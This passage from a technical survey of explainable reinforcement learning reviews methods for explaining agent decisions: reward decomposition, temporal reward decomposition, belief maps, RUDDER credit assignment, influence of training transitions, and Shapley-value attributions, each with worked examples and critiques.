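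Reward bars helped much less with predictions. At one point, 77% of participants guessed wrong, and 13 of the 19 who guessed right (68%) had seen the bars. That could easily be chance, since about half of all participants had seen them. At another point, everyone who had seen only the bars guessed wrong, apparently because the choice depended on the agent's own health, which the bars don't show. At three points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

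The study is therefore reasonable evidence that reward bars help people describe an agent, especially its mistakes, but not that they help people predict what it will do. Anderson and colleagues also designed the game to have few actions and clear reward types, so the bars may help less in tasks with more actions or less clear reward types.

### The gopher and the ground

An RDX shows which kind of reward favours an action, but not which part of the screen the estimate depends on. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, try to provide both. Their main example is the Atari game Gopher, where a farmer protects carrots. In their version, hitting the gopher earns 0.8 and filling a hole in the ground earns 0.15. In one state, the agent moves left instead of moving left and striking at the same time:

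| | Gopher reward | Ground reward | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Left and strike | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

The gopher reward accounts for the preference, and the ground reward counts slightly against it. To show which parts of the state these contributions come from, Lu and colleagues trained a separate mask for each reward. Each mask hides as much of the state as possible while keeping what is needed to predict its reward. One mask highlighted the gopher and the farmer, and the other highlighted the ground.

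Lu and colleagues conclude that the agent was moving into position to collect both rewards at once. The next state did bring a reward of 0.95, the sum of the two. But the Q-values support only half of this explanation, since moving left had a slightly lower expected ground reward than the alternative. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their interpretations are subjective and leave a user study to future work.

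The masks also lose information that the agent uses. The agent chose the same action from the masked state as from the full state about 85% of the time in Gopher, but 66% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks for ghosts and energy pills often looked alike, because Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating a pill.

### Predicted features of the future

Some consequences matter to a decision without having a reward of their own. Lin, Lam and Fern handle these with embedded self-predictions. A designer first lists features of the future that people can understand, such as how much energy the agent will use. For each action, a network predicts the discounted total of every feature under the agent's own policy:

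$$F_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[f_i(s_0,a_0) + \gamma f_i(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 f_i(s_2,a_2) + \dots\big]$$

A second network, C, computes the Q-value from these predictions alone, so Q̂(s,a) = C(F(s,a)). The predictions are "embedded" because the agent can't evaluate an action without them. A separate model added after training to predict the same features might be unrelated to how the agent chooses.

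Reward components simply add up, but C can combine its inputs in any way. To divide the Q-gap, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, which move in a straight line from the predictions for action b to those for action a and average the slope of C along the way:

$$\text{share}_i = \big(F_i(s,a) - F_i(s,b)\big) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial F_i}\Big(F(s,b) + t\,\big(F(s,a) - F(s,b)\big)\Big)\,dt$$

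Suppose C multiplies two features. The predictions are 3 and 4 for action a and 1 and 2 for action b, so the Q-values are 12 and 2 and the gap is 10. Both features rise by 2 on the way from b to a. The slope for each feature is the value of the other. The second feature averages 3 along the way, so the first feature's share is 2 × 3 = 6. The first feature averages 2, so the second feature's share is 2 × 2 = 4. The two shares sum to the gap. Lin and colleagues can then use an MSX to shorten a long list of shares.

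The drawback of this flexibility is that the reader has to accept the weights. "Left is better by 3 because it saves fuel" makes sense when fuel is part of the reward. When fuel is only a feature, the 3 also depends on the weight C has learned to give fuel in that situation, and the explanation doesn't justify that weight.

### When the rewards arrive

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split Q-values by time step. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, makes the network output N + 1 numbers for each action instead of one:

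$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r_1] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_2] + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}\,\mathbb{E}[r_N] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i>N} \gamma^{i-1} r_i\Big]$$

The last term covers all rewards after step N. Training works much like Q-learning, except that the reward estimates for the next state shift by one place. For example, the reward the agent expects three steps from now should match, after discounting, the reward it expects two steps from the next state.

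Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that can go down and collect four coins worth 1 point each, or go up to a treasure chest worth 4 points. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for going down and 3.26 for going up.

| Step | Down | Up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0 | +0.95 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.90 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0 | +0.86 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 3.26 | −2.45 |
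| Total | 3.52 | 3.26 | +0.26 |

Both routes are worth 4 points before discounting, and the drone prefers down only because the coins arrive sooner. An RDX would give +3.52 for coins and −3.26 for treasure, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the drone values coins more highly.

In the Atari game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing. The expected rewards differed by one spike in each direction and then became the same again. Firing now brings the same reward sooner than waiting does, most likely because an agent that waits would fire a moment later. Suppose the reward is 1, γ = 0.99 and waiting delays it from the fourth step to the sixth. Its discounted value falls from 0.970 to 0.951, a Q-gap of about 0.02. The gap could also be 0.02 if one action led to a slightly larger reward at the same time, or if the two actions led to rewards of very different sizes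 and timing with nearly equal discounted totals. Comparing the expected rewards at each time step distinguishes these cases.

Researchers can also make a separate saliency map for each expected future reward, whereas an ordinary map of the Q-value combines them. In one Breakout frame, the reward expected at the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the reward expected 40 steps later depended more on the bricks.

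Towers and colleagues added the method to existing Atari agents by retraining them. With N = 25, the retrained agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. These scores suggest that adding the method does little harm to play. They don't show that it improves play, because they come from one training run per game and the retrained agents had more training. The explanations also describe the retrained agent, which may not make every decision for the same reasons as the original.

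### Where the agent expects to go

We can also group expected rewards by the states in which the agent collects them. Saulières reviews explanations based on expected outcomes, of which 16 use future states and 10 use rewards.

Yau and colleagues argue that an agent has to record its intended outcomes while it learns. Two routes can have the same value, as in their fork example, so they conclude that no method can recover those outcomes from a conventionally trained agent afterwards. This is right if the method has only the Q-values, but someone with a simulator can run the trained agent and see where it goes.

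Yau and colleagues reply that a simulation shows what the agent will do, whereas they want to know which future its Q-values came from. The two can differ if the agent trained on unrepresentative experience. In Blackjack, they trained one agent on a small, fixed set of games. It stopped drawing cards too early because, according to its records, its expected rate of going over 21 was much higher than a well-trained agent's.

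They call these records belief maps. For each state and action, a belief map H(s,a) lists how often the agent expects to visit every state-action pair later on, with later visits discounted. The update is the Q-learning rule with a visit in place of the reward:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^+) - H(s,a)\big)$$

The term **1**_{s,a} is 1 for the pair the agent has just visited and 0 for all others, and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. If we multiply each expected visit by the reward for that pair and add up the results, we get the Q-value:

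$$Q(s,a) = \sum_x H(s,a)[x]\, R(x)$$

Suppose an agent that goes left at a fork receives rewards of 0, 0 and 10 over three steps. With γ = 0.9, the belief map for left has entries of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for those steps, and the Q-value is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Subtracting the map for right from the map for left would show which places account for the difference between the two Q-values.

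When the values are stored in a table, this equality holds throughout training as long as H and Q both start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. A deep Q-network starts from random weights, so the equality is no longer guaranteed, although Yau and colleagues still found the maps informative. They recommend the method mainly for small problems, since each map needs an entry for every state-action pair.

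The maps are easiest to interpret once learning has finished. In a game where a taxi fetches a passenger, Yau and colleagues contrast moving east with moving south and describe the two routes as equally good. The learned Q-values were 7.71 for east and 7.08 for south. All rewards in this game are whole numbers, nothing is random and γ was 1, so the true optimal values would also be whole numbers. If the routes are equal, the agent's preference for east came from incomplete learning, and comparing destinations can't explain it.

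### An explanation that someone can use

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) argue that a user can't do much with an explanation based only on expected utility. In their example, a robot takes the long way around a wall because that route has a higher expected utility. If the explanation is that the short route passes a staircase where the robot might fall, the user can block off the stairs.

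Their method trains a separate model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward:

$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_b U_c(s',b)$$

Because U_c is an absolute value, it measures how strongly a source affects a state, whether the effect is good or bad. The program then compares the route the agent would take with the route the user suggests, and puts the largest differences into a sentence.

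This works with any kind of agent, including actor-critic agents. But each predictor uses its own best next action, just as HRA does, so the influences may not add up to the agent's Q-values. Alabdulkarim and colleagues found that adding the positive influences and subtracting the negative ones predicted the agent's action 72% of the time, and 83% in states where at least one influence was strong. In the remaining cases, this calculation predicted a different action from the one the influences are supposed to explain.

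In one study, 81 participants had to predict whether an agent would go up or down in a grid with coloured shapes, some of them dangerous. The first round was rigged so that everyone guessed wrong and then saw an explanation. The next two rounds tested what they had learned.

| Explanation | Both predictions correct | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of dangers and goal | 86% | 81% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 67% | 48% |
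| Heat map of state values | 63% | 32% |
| None | 55% | – |

For predictions, only the difference between the influence explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The comparison also favours the new method, because its sentences told people which objects were dangerous, which they needed to know for the next round. The study doesn't include reward bars, and a bar labelled "blue obstacles" might have helped just as much.

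Named components therefore answer much of the objection, provided that the names refer to things the user can change. "Going up loses 3 points for falls down the stairs" is still a comparison of utilities, but it gives the user an idea of what to do, whereas "Going up loses 3 points for velocity shaping" helps only the person who designed the reward. Even a good name doesn't identify which staircase is the problem or when the robot would reach it. For that, the user needs a belief map, a split by time step or a comparison of routes.

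### When the reward has no natural parts

Some tasks have only one reward, such as a point for winning. An RDX then has a single bar, which is just the Q-gap. We could learn to split the reward into parts, but requiring the parts to add up to the right total is a very weak constraint. In the two-feature example, we could divide the reward into a·S1 + 10a and 100·S2 − 10a. These add up to the correct reward in every state, but the RDX for +1 over −1 is now +21 and −20 instead of +1 and 0. We could also split the reward into two equal halves and get two bars of 0.5.

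*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) adds two requirements to rule out such splits. No part may be trivial, such as a reward that is zero everywhere, and the agent should be able to collect each part without collecting the others. These requirements suit a game with several kinds of fruit, but are less suitable when one reward depends on another, as the reward for ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man depends on the energy pills. Learned parts also come without names, so when Lu and colleagues had their system learn the split in Gopher, they had to check afterwards which part stood for the gopher and which for the ground.

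A designer who defines the parts by hand faces a similar choice. In the racing example, the designer could split the +3 for race position into +8 for overtaking and −5 for being overtaken. The Q-gap would still be 2, but the disadvantage d would rise from 6 to 11, and the MSX would consist of overtaking and progress as reasons for the preferred action and both −5 reasons against it.

Splitting by time step or by state avoids the problem because neither needs named rewards. But in a game like chess, which has a single reward at the end, the split by time step would only show when the agent expects the game to end and how likely it is to win. A belief map could show the positions on the way there, but chess has too many positions to store in a table. Embedded self-predictions are more promising because a designer can ask for predictions about lost pieces or the safety of the king, even though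 neither earns any reward.

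## How much a past event matters

Suppose an agent picks up a key, walks down a corridor and unlocks a door, which earns it 10 points and ends the episode. Asking how much the key mattered could mean three things:

- How did picking up the key change the agent's Q-values at the door?
- How much did picking it up contribute to the 10 points?
- Which experiences during training taught the agent to value keys?

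How much the key matters to the agent's Q-values at the door can differ from how much credit an earlier action deserves for obtaining it. If the agent had started the episode with the key, the key would matter just as much to those Q-values, but no action in the episode would deserve credit for it.

### Earlier events and present Q-values

When the agent stands at the door with the key, unlocking the door has a Q-value of 10 and walking away has a Q-value of 0. Without the key, both are 0. Picking up the key therefore raised the Q-gap at the door from 0 to 10.

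If the state contains everything that affects future rewards, Q(s,a) is the same however the agent reached s, and a past event can matter only by having changed the present state. For example, getting a key earlier matters only because the present state includes whether the agent has the key.

Some agents see only part of the state, such as the current camera image, and use a network with memory to make up for it. If the image doesn't show the key, their Q-values can depend directly on what they saw many steps ago. To measure that dependence, we have to change the earlier observations and run the network again. An agent without memory would learn the same Q-value for the door with or without the key, even though the true Q-value depends on the key.

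Wang and colleagues measure temporal importance for the simpler case, in which the state is complete. They chain copies of their one-step causal model, so that each step's features and action affect the next step's features. They then change one earlier feature or action, hold the recovered noise fixed, and score the effect on the present decision as in the one-step case. They assume the system is stationary, meaning the same equations apply at every step.

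Those equations determine how quickly the effect of a past event fades. In the irrigation problem, each day's humidity is 0.3 times the previous day's humidity plus 0.7 times the new precipitation. Raising humidity by 1 therefore raises it by 0.3 a day later, 0.09 after two days and 0.027 after three. But crop weight carries over from day to day, so early changes to it last.

For Blackjack, Wang and colleagues chained five steps and computed the Q-value-based importance of earlier events for the last decision. The importance of the hand total and the dealer's card was flat over the past steps, while more recent actions were more important than earlier ones.

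The flat lines follow from the rules of the game. The dealer's visible card never changes, and each new hand total is the old total plus the card drawn. Because the method keeps the same cards, an extra point at any step normally remains in the final total. The main exceptions occur when the extra point changes an earlier action or makes an ace count as 1 instead of 11. The stationarity assumption also holds, because the simulation puts each card back after drawing it. With a finite deck, earlier cards would change the odds of later ones, and the three features would no longer be a complete state.

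The rise for past actions is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues say that an action far in the past should generally have a smaller impact, but a card drawn early adds points to the final hand just as a late one does. The alternative to drawing is also a problem, because if the player had stuck earlier, the game would have ended and there would be no later decision to explain.

The causal model can produce a later hand anyway, though it may be an odd one. Suppose the player has 12 and draws a 9. The average card is worth about 6.5, so a well-fitted equation predicts 18.5 after a draw, and the recovered noise is 2.5. If we change the action to sticking and the equation predicts an unchanged hand of 12, the model still adds the noise and gets 14.5. The scores for past actions may therefore reflect the fitted model more than the game of Blackjack.

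Wang and colleagues leave out the last action's importance to itself, saying it is always 1. That is true of the action-based score, but their chart shows the Q-value-based score. If we change the last action and keep the state, the Q-value-based score is the size of the difference in Q-value between drawing and sticking, which does not have to be 1.

The importance of past features also depends on the assumed causal arrows. In the car experiment, the previous step's distance from the start has the same peak importance as the current step's distance from the start. The previous step's remaining distance has zero importance, even though either distance determines the other.

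### Crediting each step with part of the return

Even if we know how the key changed the Q-values at the door, we don't know how to divide the 10 points among the steps that led to them. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, do this in order to speed up learning when the reward comes late. They move the reward from the end of the episode to the steps that made it more likely. Ideally, each step's expected credit is the change in Q-value since the previous step:

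$$c_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The first step gets its own Q-value as credit. The formula assumes that the whole reward arrives at the end and that there is no discounting.

Suppose the agent is still learning. It picks up the key half the time, and when it has the key it unlocks the door 80% of the time. When it enters the first room, its expected return is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4. Picking up the key raises this to 0.8 × 10 = 8.

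| Step | Q-value | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the room | 4 | +4 | 0 |
| Pick up the key | 8 | +4 | +4 |
| Walk down the corridor | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlock the door | 10 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | | 10 | |

The credits sum to the return because the intermediate Q-values cancel. If the agent picks up the key but then walks away from the door, the last step gets −8 and the total is 0. Picking up the key still gets +4, so a good action keeps its credit even when a later mistake undoes its benefit.

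In this example, credit and advantage are the same after the first step. In general they differ by a term for luck:

$$c_t = \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big) + \big(V(s_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)$$

The first bracket is the advantage. The second, the luck term, is how much better or worse the new state is than expected after the agent's previous action. Suppose a thief steals the key half the time just after the agent picks it up. Picking up the key then has a Q-value of 4, while walking on with it has a Q-value of 8. If the thief doesn't steal the key, walking down the corridor gets a credit of +4, although the agent had no choice there and the advantage is zero. When we compare two actions in the same state after the same previous step, the luck term cancels and the difference in credit is the Q-gap.

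Both measures have a problem when the agent is competent. If the agent always picks up the key and always unlocks the door, its Q-value is 10 from the moment it enters the room, so entering gets all the credit and picking up the key gets none. This doesn't matter much for RUDDER's purpose, since such an agent has nothing left to learn, but it makes the credits a poor explanation of why a well-trained agent succeeded.

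In practice, the exact Q-values aren't available, so RUDDER trains an LSTM, a network with memory, to predict the final return at every step of an episode. It uses the changes in this prediction as credits. If the credits don't add up to the actual return, the difference becomes an extra reward at the end. Each episode's total reward therefore stays the same, and so do the optimal policies.

The network could still learn to ignore the key. An open door is enough to predict a return of 10, so the network's prediction might change only when the door opens. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. They address it by giving the network the changes between consecutive steps, so that it has to register the key when the agent picks it up. In their Atari experiments, they also include the current frame, which may bring back part of the problem if the screen shows what the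 agent has already achieved.

In one artificial task, an agent could defuse a bomb for a delayed reward or run away for small immediate ones. RUDDER learned significantly faster than all the alternatives at every delay tested. The results for 52 Atari games were less clear. RUDDER learned faster than the baseline in 32 games and had the higher final score in 29, and neither count would be very surprising if the two were equally good. It did considerably better in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, RUDDER credited the actions that steered the ball into the pins. That is a sensible explanation of the score, but the researchers didn't test the credits as explanations.

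*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two other ways to divide the return. One fits a reward for each step so that the rewards sum to the return, and the other spreads the return evenly. An even split would give each of the four steps in the key example 2.5 points, including the walk down the corridor. As with reward components, the parts can add up to the right total without being a meaningful division.

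### Actions that made an outcome more likely

A user may care about an outcome that has no reward of its own, such as whether the agent ended up in a particular room. Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023), in *Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation*, let the user choose any condition d that is either true or false of a state. For each action in a recorded history, they compute the probability that d will hold k steps later if the agent follows its policy. The importance of the action is the difference between this probability and the average for the other available actions:

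$$\text{imp}_d(s,a) = P(d \mid s,a) - \underset{b \neq a}{\text{avg}}\; P(d \mid s,b)$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. If we defined a reward of 1 for satisfying d after k steps, P(d | s,a) would be the Q-value for that reward, and the score would be a Q-gap with the average alternative as the foil. Computing the score requires a model of the environment but not the agent's own Q-values.

This measure works for the competent agent with the key. If d is "the door is open", picking up the key guarantees d and leaving it rules d out, so picking it up scores 1. RUDDER's credit for the same action would be 0.

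Saulières and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, where the agent moves in the intended direction 60% of the time and slips to each side 20% of the time. They scored the five actions in one history by how much each mattered for falling into a hole, and got −0.32, 0.32, −0.26, −0.29 and −0.12. The second action had at least a 60% chance of sending the agent into a hole, but the agent slipped and survived. The action's score therefore reflects the risk the agent took but not the lucky slip, which RUDDER's credits would have included.

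The method sets k to the length of the history for every action, so for a late action the calculation runs past the end of the recorded history. This makes little difference for a lasting condition, such as being in a hole, but for a temporary one, such as being in a certain part of the map, the score may be for a moment the user didn't ask about.

Computing the scores exactly can take a very long time. With three possible outcomes per step, there are 243 paths over five steps and about 3.5 billion over 20. Saulières and colleagues prove that the problem is #W[1]-hard, which roughly means that there is probably no algorithm whose running time stays manageable as k grows. Their proof uses an agent that visits random points in a network and colours them red. If we know the probability that all the red points are directly connected to one another, we can calculate how many such groups the network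 contains, and counting those groups is known to be hard.

The approximations save time by assuming that the last n transitions are always the most likely ones. In the Frozen Lake history, the risky action scored 0.315 in the exact calculation and between 0.30 and 0.47 in the approximations. Its score was always the highest of the five.

The hardness result concerns exact probabilities in the worst case, so it is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Frozen Lake has only 100 cells, so a program can merge all paths that lead to the same cell. In larger problems, 10,000 simulated runs would estimate each probability with a standard error of at most 0.005, however long the history is. By contrast, assuming that the most likely transitions occurred can introduce an error that more computation of the same kind doesn't remove.

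A later method, presented in *Backward Explanations via Redefinition of Predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024), works backwards through long histories. In the paper's example, Bob works, shops, watches TV, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads, and the user asks why he isn't hungry at the end. Eating is the most important of the last four actions. Just before eating, Bob was hungry and had a full fridge, so that state becomes the new condition to explain. Shopping is the most important of the four actions before eating. The resulting explanation is that Bob shopped and then ate.

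Choosing the new condition is the difficult step. The method looks for a small set of features from the earlier state. In a chosen proportion of all states that share those features, the original outcome must be at least as likely as it was in the earlier state. Finding such a set is computationally hard, and there can be exponentially many, so in practice the program uses only one. A different set could lead to a different chain of important actions.

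In a Connect 4 game with 12 moves, the method selected four as important. However, it always picks the highest-scoring action in each stretch, so it presents one to the user as important even if none made much difference. It stops only when it reaches the start of the history or when the chosen state has no chance of satisfying the condition.

### Training experience behind a value estimate

The third question looks for causes before the episode began. A direct way to answer it is to remove an experience from the training data and see what changes. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, do this for estimates of how well a policy would perform, based on data collected under a different policy. This matters in medicine, where trying out a new policy on patients could be dangerous. The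 influence of a transition j, a single recorded step, is

$$I_j = \hat v_{-j} - \hat v$$

Here v̂ is the estimated value of the policy and v̂₋ⱼ is the estimate without transition j. Dividing the size of the influence by the size of v̂ gives a percentage.

In the main version of Gottesman and colleagues' method, the Q-value of a state and action is an average over similar recorded transitions. If four transitions give values of 10, 10, 10 and 2, the estimate is 8, and removing the last one raises it to 10. If there were 39 tens and one 2, removing the 2 would raise the estimate only from 9.8 to 10. Changing the Q-value at one state also affects the estimates for earlier states that lead to it. They derive formulas for the exact total effect of removing a transition, so they don't have to repeat the estimation for each one.

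They flag transitions with an influence above 5% and show them to an expert. In a cancer simulator, the value estimate was off by less than 1% in a case with no flagged transitions. In a second case, the flagged transitions showed typical responses to treatment, and the error was 8%. In a third, they showed very unusual responses, and the error was 23%. In a fourth, an influential sequence ended in a situation with no similar data, and the error was 38%. The method can reject an estimate like the last one without asking an expert.

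The researchers also applied the method to records of 346 intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It flagged six of the 6,863 transitions as influential. In one, which had an influence of 29%, a patient's blood pressure seemed to drop sharply but nobody treated it. An intensive-care doctor judged that the reading was probably a measurement error or a harmless brief episode. In another, treatment appeared to come one step too late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected these two records, neither transition was influential any more.

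This is a convincing use of influence, because the flagged records pointed to specific errors that someone could check. But removing transitions one at a time can miss repeated errors, just as removing one party at a time fails in the parliament example. If the same faulty reading appeared twice, removing either copy might change very little. Influence also depends on the estimation method. On the same cancer data, three other estimators each gave a different set of five most influential patient histories.

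Gottesman and colleagues measure a transition's influence on the average value of a policy, not on a preference between actions. They also define its influence on a single Q-value. Subtracting its influence on Q(s,b) from its influence on Q(s,a) would give its influence on the Q-gap, which is the target in *D'BEAST*.

### Training experience behind an action or the return

Removing an experience is harder to simulate when the agent collects its own data, since a different update leads to different behaviour and so to different data later on. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this by looking at one round of training at a time. They study PPO, a popular actor-critic method that alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy on it. Their score for a record z in the batch is

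$$I(z) = \sum_j \big\langle \nabla f(\theta_j),\; \nabla L(\theta_j, z) \big\rangle$$

θ_j stands for the network's parameters at update j, L is the training objective and f is the target. The angle brackets measure how far the two gradients point in the same direction. A positive score means that training on the record pushed the target up.

They use two targets, neither of which is a Q-value. The action target is log π(a|s), the log-probability of one action in one state. The return target, which stands in for the expected return, is the batch average of log π(a|s) times the estimated advantage, so it rises when the policy favours actions that seem better than average.

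They used the action target to trace how a driving agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive estimated advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the situation. Later, records of following another car became the most influential. Near the end of training, most influence scores were close to zero and showed no clear pattern.

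With the return target, the most harmful records tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, for example, some bad moves had large positive estimates. Hu and colleagues confirmed the errors by simulating many episodes from the same states and actions. Using the return target to find these errors is somewhat circular because the target relies on the same noisy estimates, but they argue that the errors matter less when averaged over the batch.

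Filtering out harmful records let the agent match ordinary PPO in 20% to 67% fewer training rounds, depending on the task. These figures come from the best of several filtering rates, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. Removing a similar share of records at random made training worse, so the scores do contain useful information.

They acknowledge that their score has no clear counterfactual meaning, because it doesn't measure how the agent would differ without the record. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining influence as the change in the final target if training had continued without the record, including the effect on later data. The paper approximates this change by calculating how a small change in the record's weight would spread through later updates.

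Measuring a sample's effect over a longer period can change whether it appears helpful or harmful. In LunarLander, some samples that helped stabilise the lander looked harmful over a single round but improved the agent later. Local scores also tended to overrate samples from late in an episode.

Liu and colleagues checked their scores by removing groups of records and retraining over two rounds. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.19 in one robot-control task and 0.22 in another, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a local score like the one Hu and colleagues use. All these correlations are low, so an individual score is weak evidence that a particular record mattered. The scores are more useful for filtering many records at once, which reduced the experience needed to match ordinary PPO by an average of 42.8% across six tasks, although training took slightly longer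 in two of them.

None of these experiments explains why an agent prefers one action to another. A record can raise the probability of slowing down by making acceleration less attractive, without affecting the choice between slowing down and changing lanes. *BXRL* proposes adapting Hu and colleagues' method to contrastive questions, but doesn't implement this. One suitable target would be log π(a|s) − log π(b|s). For an agent that applies a softmax to its Q-values, this equals the Q-gap divided by the temperature, so the scores would show which training records widened or narrowed the gap.

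## Importance to value, to the policy's output and to performance

A feature can matter to the return an agent expects, to the actions it takes or to how well it performs. Beechey and colleagues call these predictions, behaviour and outcomes. Because a feature may matter to one but not the others, they compute separate Shapley values for each. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) introduced an earlier version of their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning).

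### Predictions, behaviour and outcomes

In all three cases the players are the state features, and only the payoff f(C) of a group of known features changes. Let p(s′|s_C) be how often the agent is in state s′, out of all the times it is in a state that matches s in the features C. For predictions, the payoff is the average value estimate over those matching states:

$$f_{\text{pred}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_C)\, \hat V(s')$$

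For behaviour, it is the average probability of the action a:

$$f_{\text{beh}}(C) = \pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_C)\, \pi(a \mid s')$$

For outcomes, it is the return that the agent would collect from s if it acted on partial information there:

$$f_{\text{out}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[G \mid s,\ \text{follow } \pi_C \text{ in } s \text{ and } \pi \text{ in all other states}\big]$$

Hiding a feature from a prediction makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still for an agent that sees every feature. In the outcome game, hiding a feature changes the agent's actions, and the return changes only because of those actions.

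Among all policies that use only the features in C, π_C comes closest to the original policy in mean squared error. Beechey and colleagues prefer it to Shi and colleagues' method of training a new agent for every set of features. But π_C imitates the original agent without allowing for the missing information. A driver who couldn't read a road sign might slow down or stop to ask, whereas π_C would choose at random among the turns the driver usually makes at junctions that otherwise look the same. A feature's contribution to performance can therefore be larger than what a sensible agent would lose without it.

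### Cases where the three disagree

The 2023 paper uses a small grid, Gridworld-A, to show that a feature can matter to a value estimate and to nothing else. The grid has two columns and three rows, and the top row is the goal. The agent loses 1 point for every move and gains 10 for reaching the goal. North is the best move everywhere, with a Q-value of 8 in the bottom row (states 1 and 2) and 9 in the middle row (states 3 and 4). The agent visits all four states equally often.

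If neither coordinate is known, the predicted Q-value for north is 8.5. Learning that y = 1 lowers it to 8, whether or not x is known, so y has a Shapley value of −0.5 in state 1 and x has a value of 0. But the agent goes north whatever it knows, and its return from state 1 is always 8, so y contributes nothing to behaviour or outcomes.

Explaining the Q-gap instead solves this problem only partly. The gap between north and east is 1 in all four states, so y gets no credit for it. The gap between north and south is 1 in the bottom row, where going south hits the wall, and 2 in the middle row, where it takes the agent further from the goal. The average gap is 1.5, so y again gets −0.5 in state 1. A Q-gap attribution can therefore give credit to a feature that has no effect on what a greedy agent does.

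In Tic-Tac-Toe, the value attribution misses features that matter. The agent and its opponent both play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw and every position has a value of 0. All nine squares therefore get a prediction score of zero, even in a position where the agent must take the bottom-centre square to stop the opponent from winning. The outcome scores in that position are highest for the opponent's two marks, since an agent that couldn't see them would often fail to block.

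This failure comes from using the state value and doesn't affect all Q-values. The blocking move has a Q-value of 0 and every other move has −1, so the Q-values show that the agent has to block. An attribution of the gap between 0 and −1 could reflect this.

A feature can also matter to the policy without affecting performance. In an example from the 2023 paper, an agent reaches a junction where turning left and turning right lead to equally short routes. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign is very important to the agent's choice but contributes nothing to its performance.

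Beechey and colleagues later gave a fuller version with numbers. A self-driving car reaches a sign that points right and reads 10 miles. It turns right, although left would be just as good. The next sign points left and reads 2 miles. The car turns left and arrives, whereas turning right would have taken it off the map. The car loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for arriving. The table shows the contribution of the sign's direction, which equals the contribution of the distance in every case.

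| | Predicted return | Probability of the turn taken | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Second junction | +0.25 | +0.25 | +2.5 |

The direction lowers the predicted return at the first junction because a sign pointing right means the car still has two moves to go.

The equal scores for distance are harder to defend, because distance gets half the credit for the car's behaviour even though the car follows the arrows and doesn't use the distance. This happens under the conditional approach because, in these two states, the distance is enough to tell which way the arrow points. If we assume the car turns at random when it can't see the arrow, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0.

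A feature's contribution can even be positive for one target and negative for another. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent has three guesses to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs, and it loses 1 point for each wrong guess. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. This clue contributes positively to the agent's next guess and to the agent's return. It contributes negatively to the predicted return, because the agent now expects to lose half a point. If the clue had been that no letters were in the right place, only BB would have remained and the agent would have expected to lose nothing.

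### Features that hurt, and averages over states

Contributions to performance can be negative. In another small grid, Gridworld-B, the best move is east in state 1 and north everywhere else. States 1 and 2 are both in the bottom row, so knowing only y makes the agent more likely to go east in state 2 as well. That is the wrong move there, so y's contribution is negative. In the Taxi task, knowing the destination hurts performance before the pick-up because it makes π_C more likely to drive there too early.

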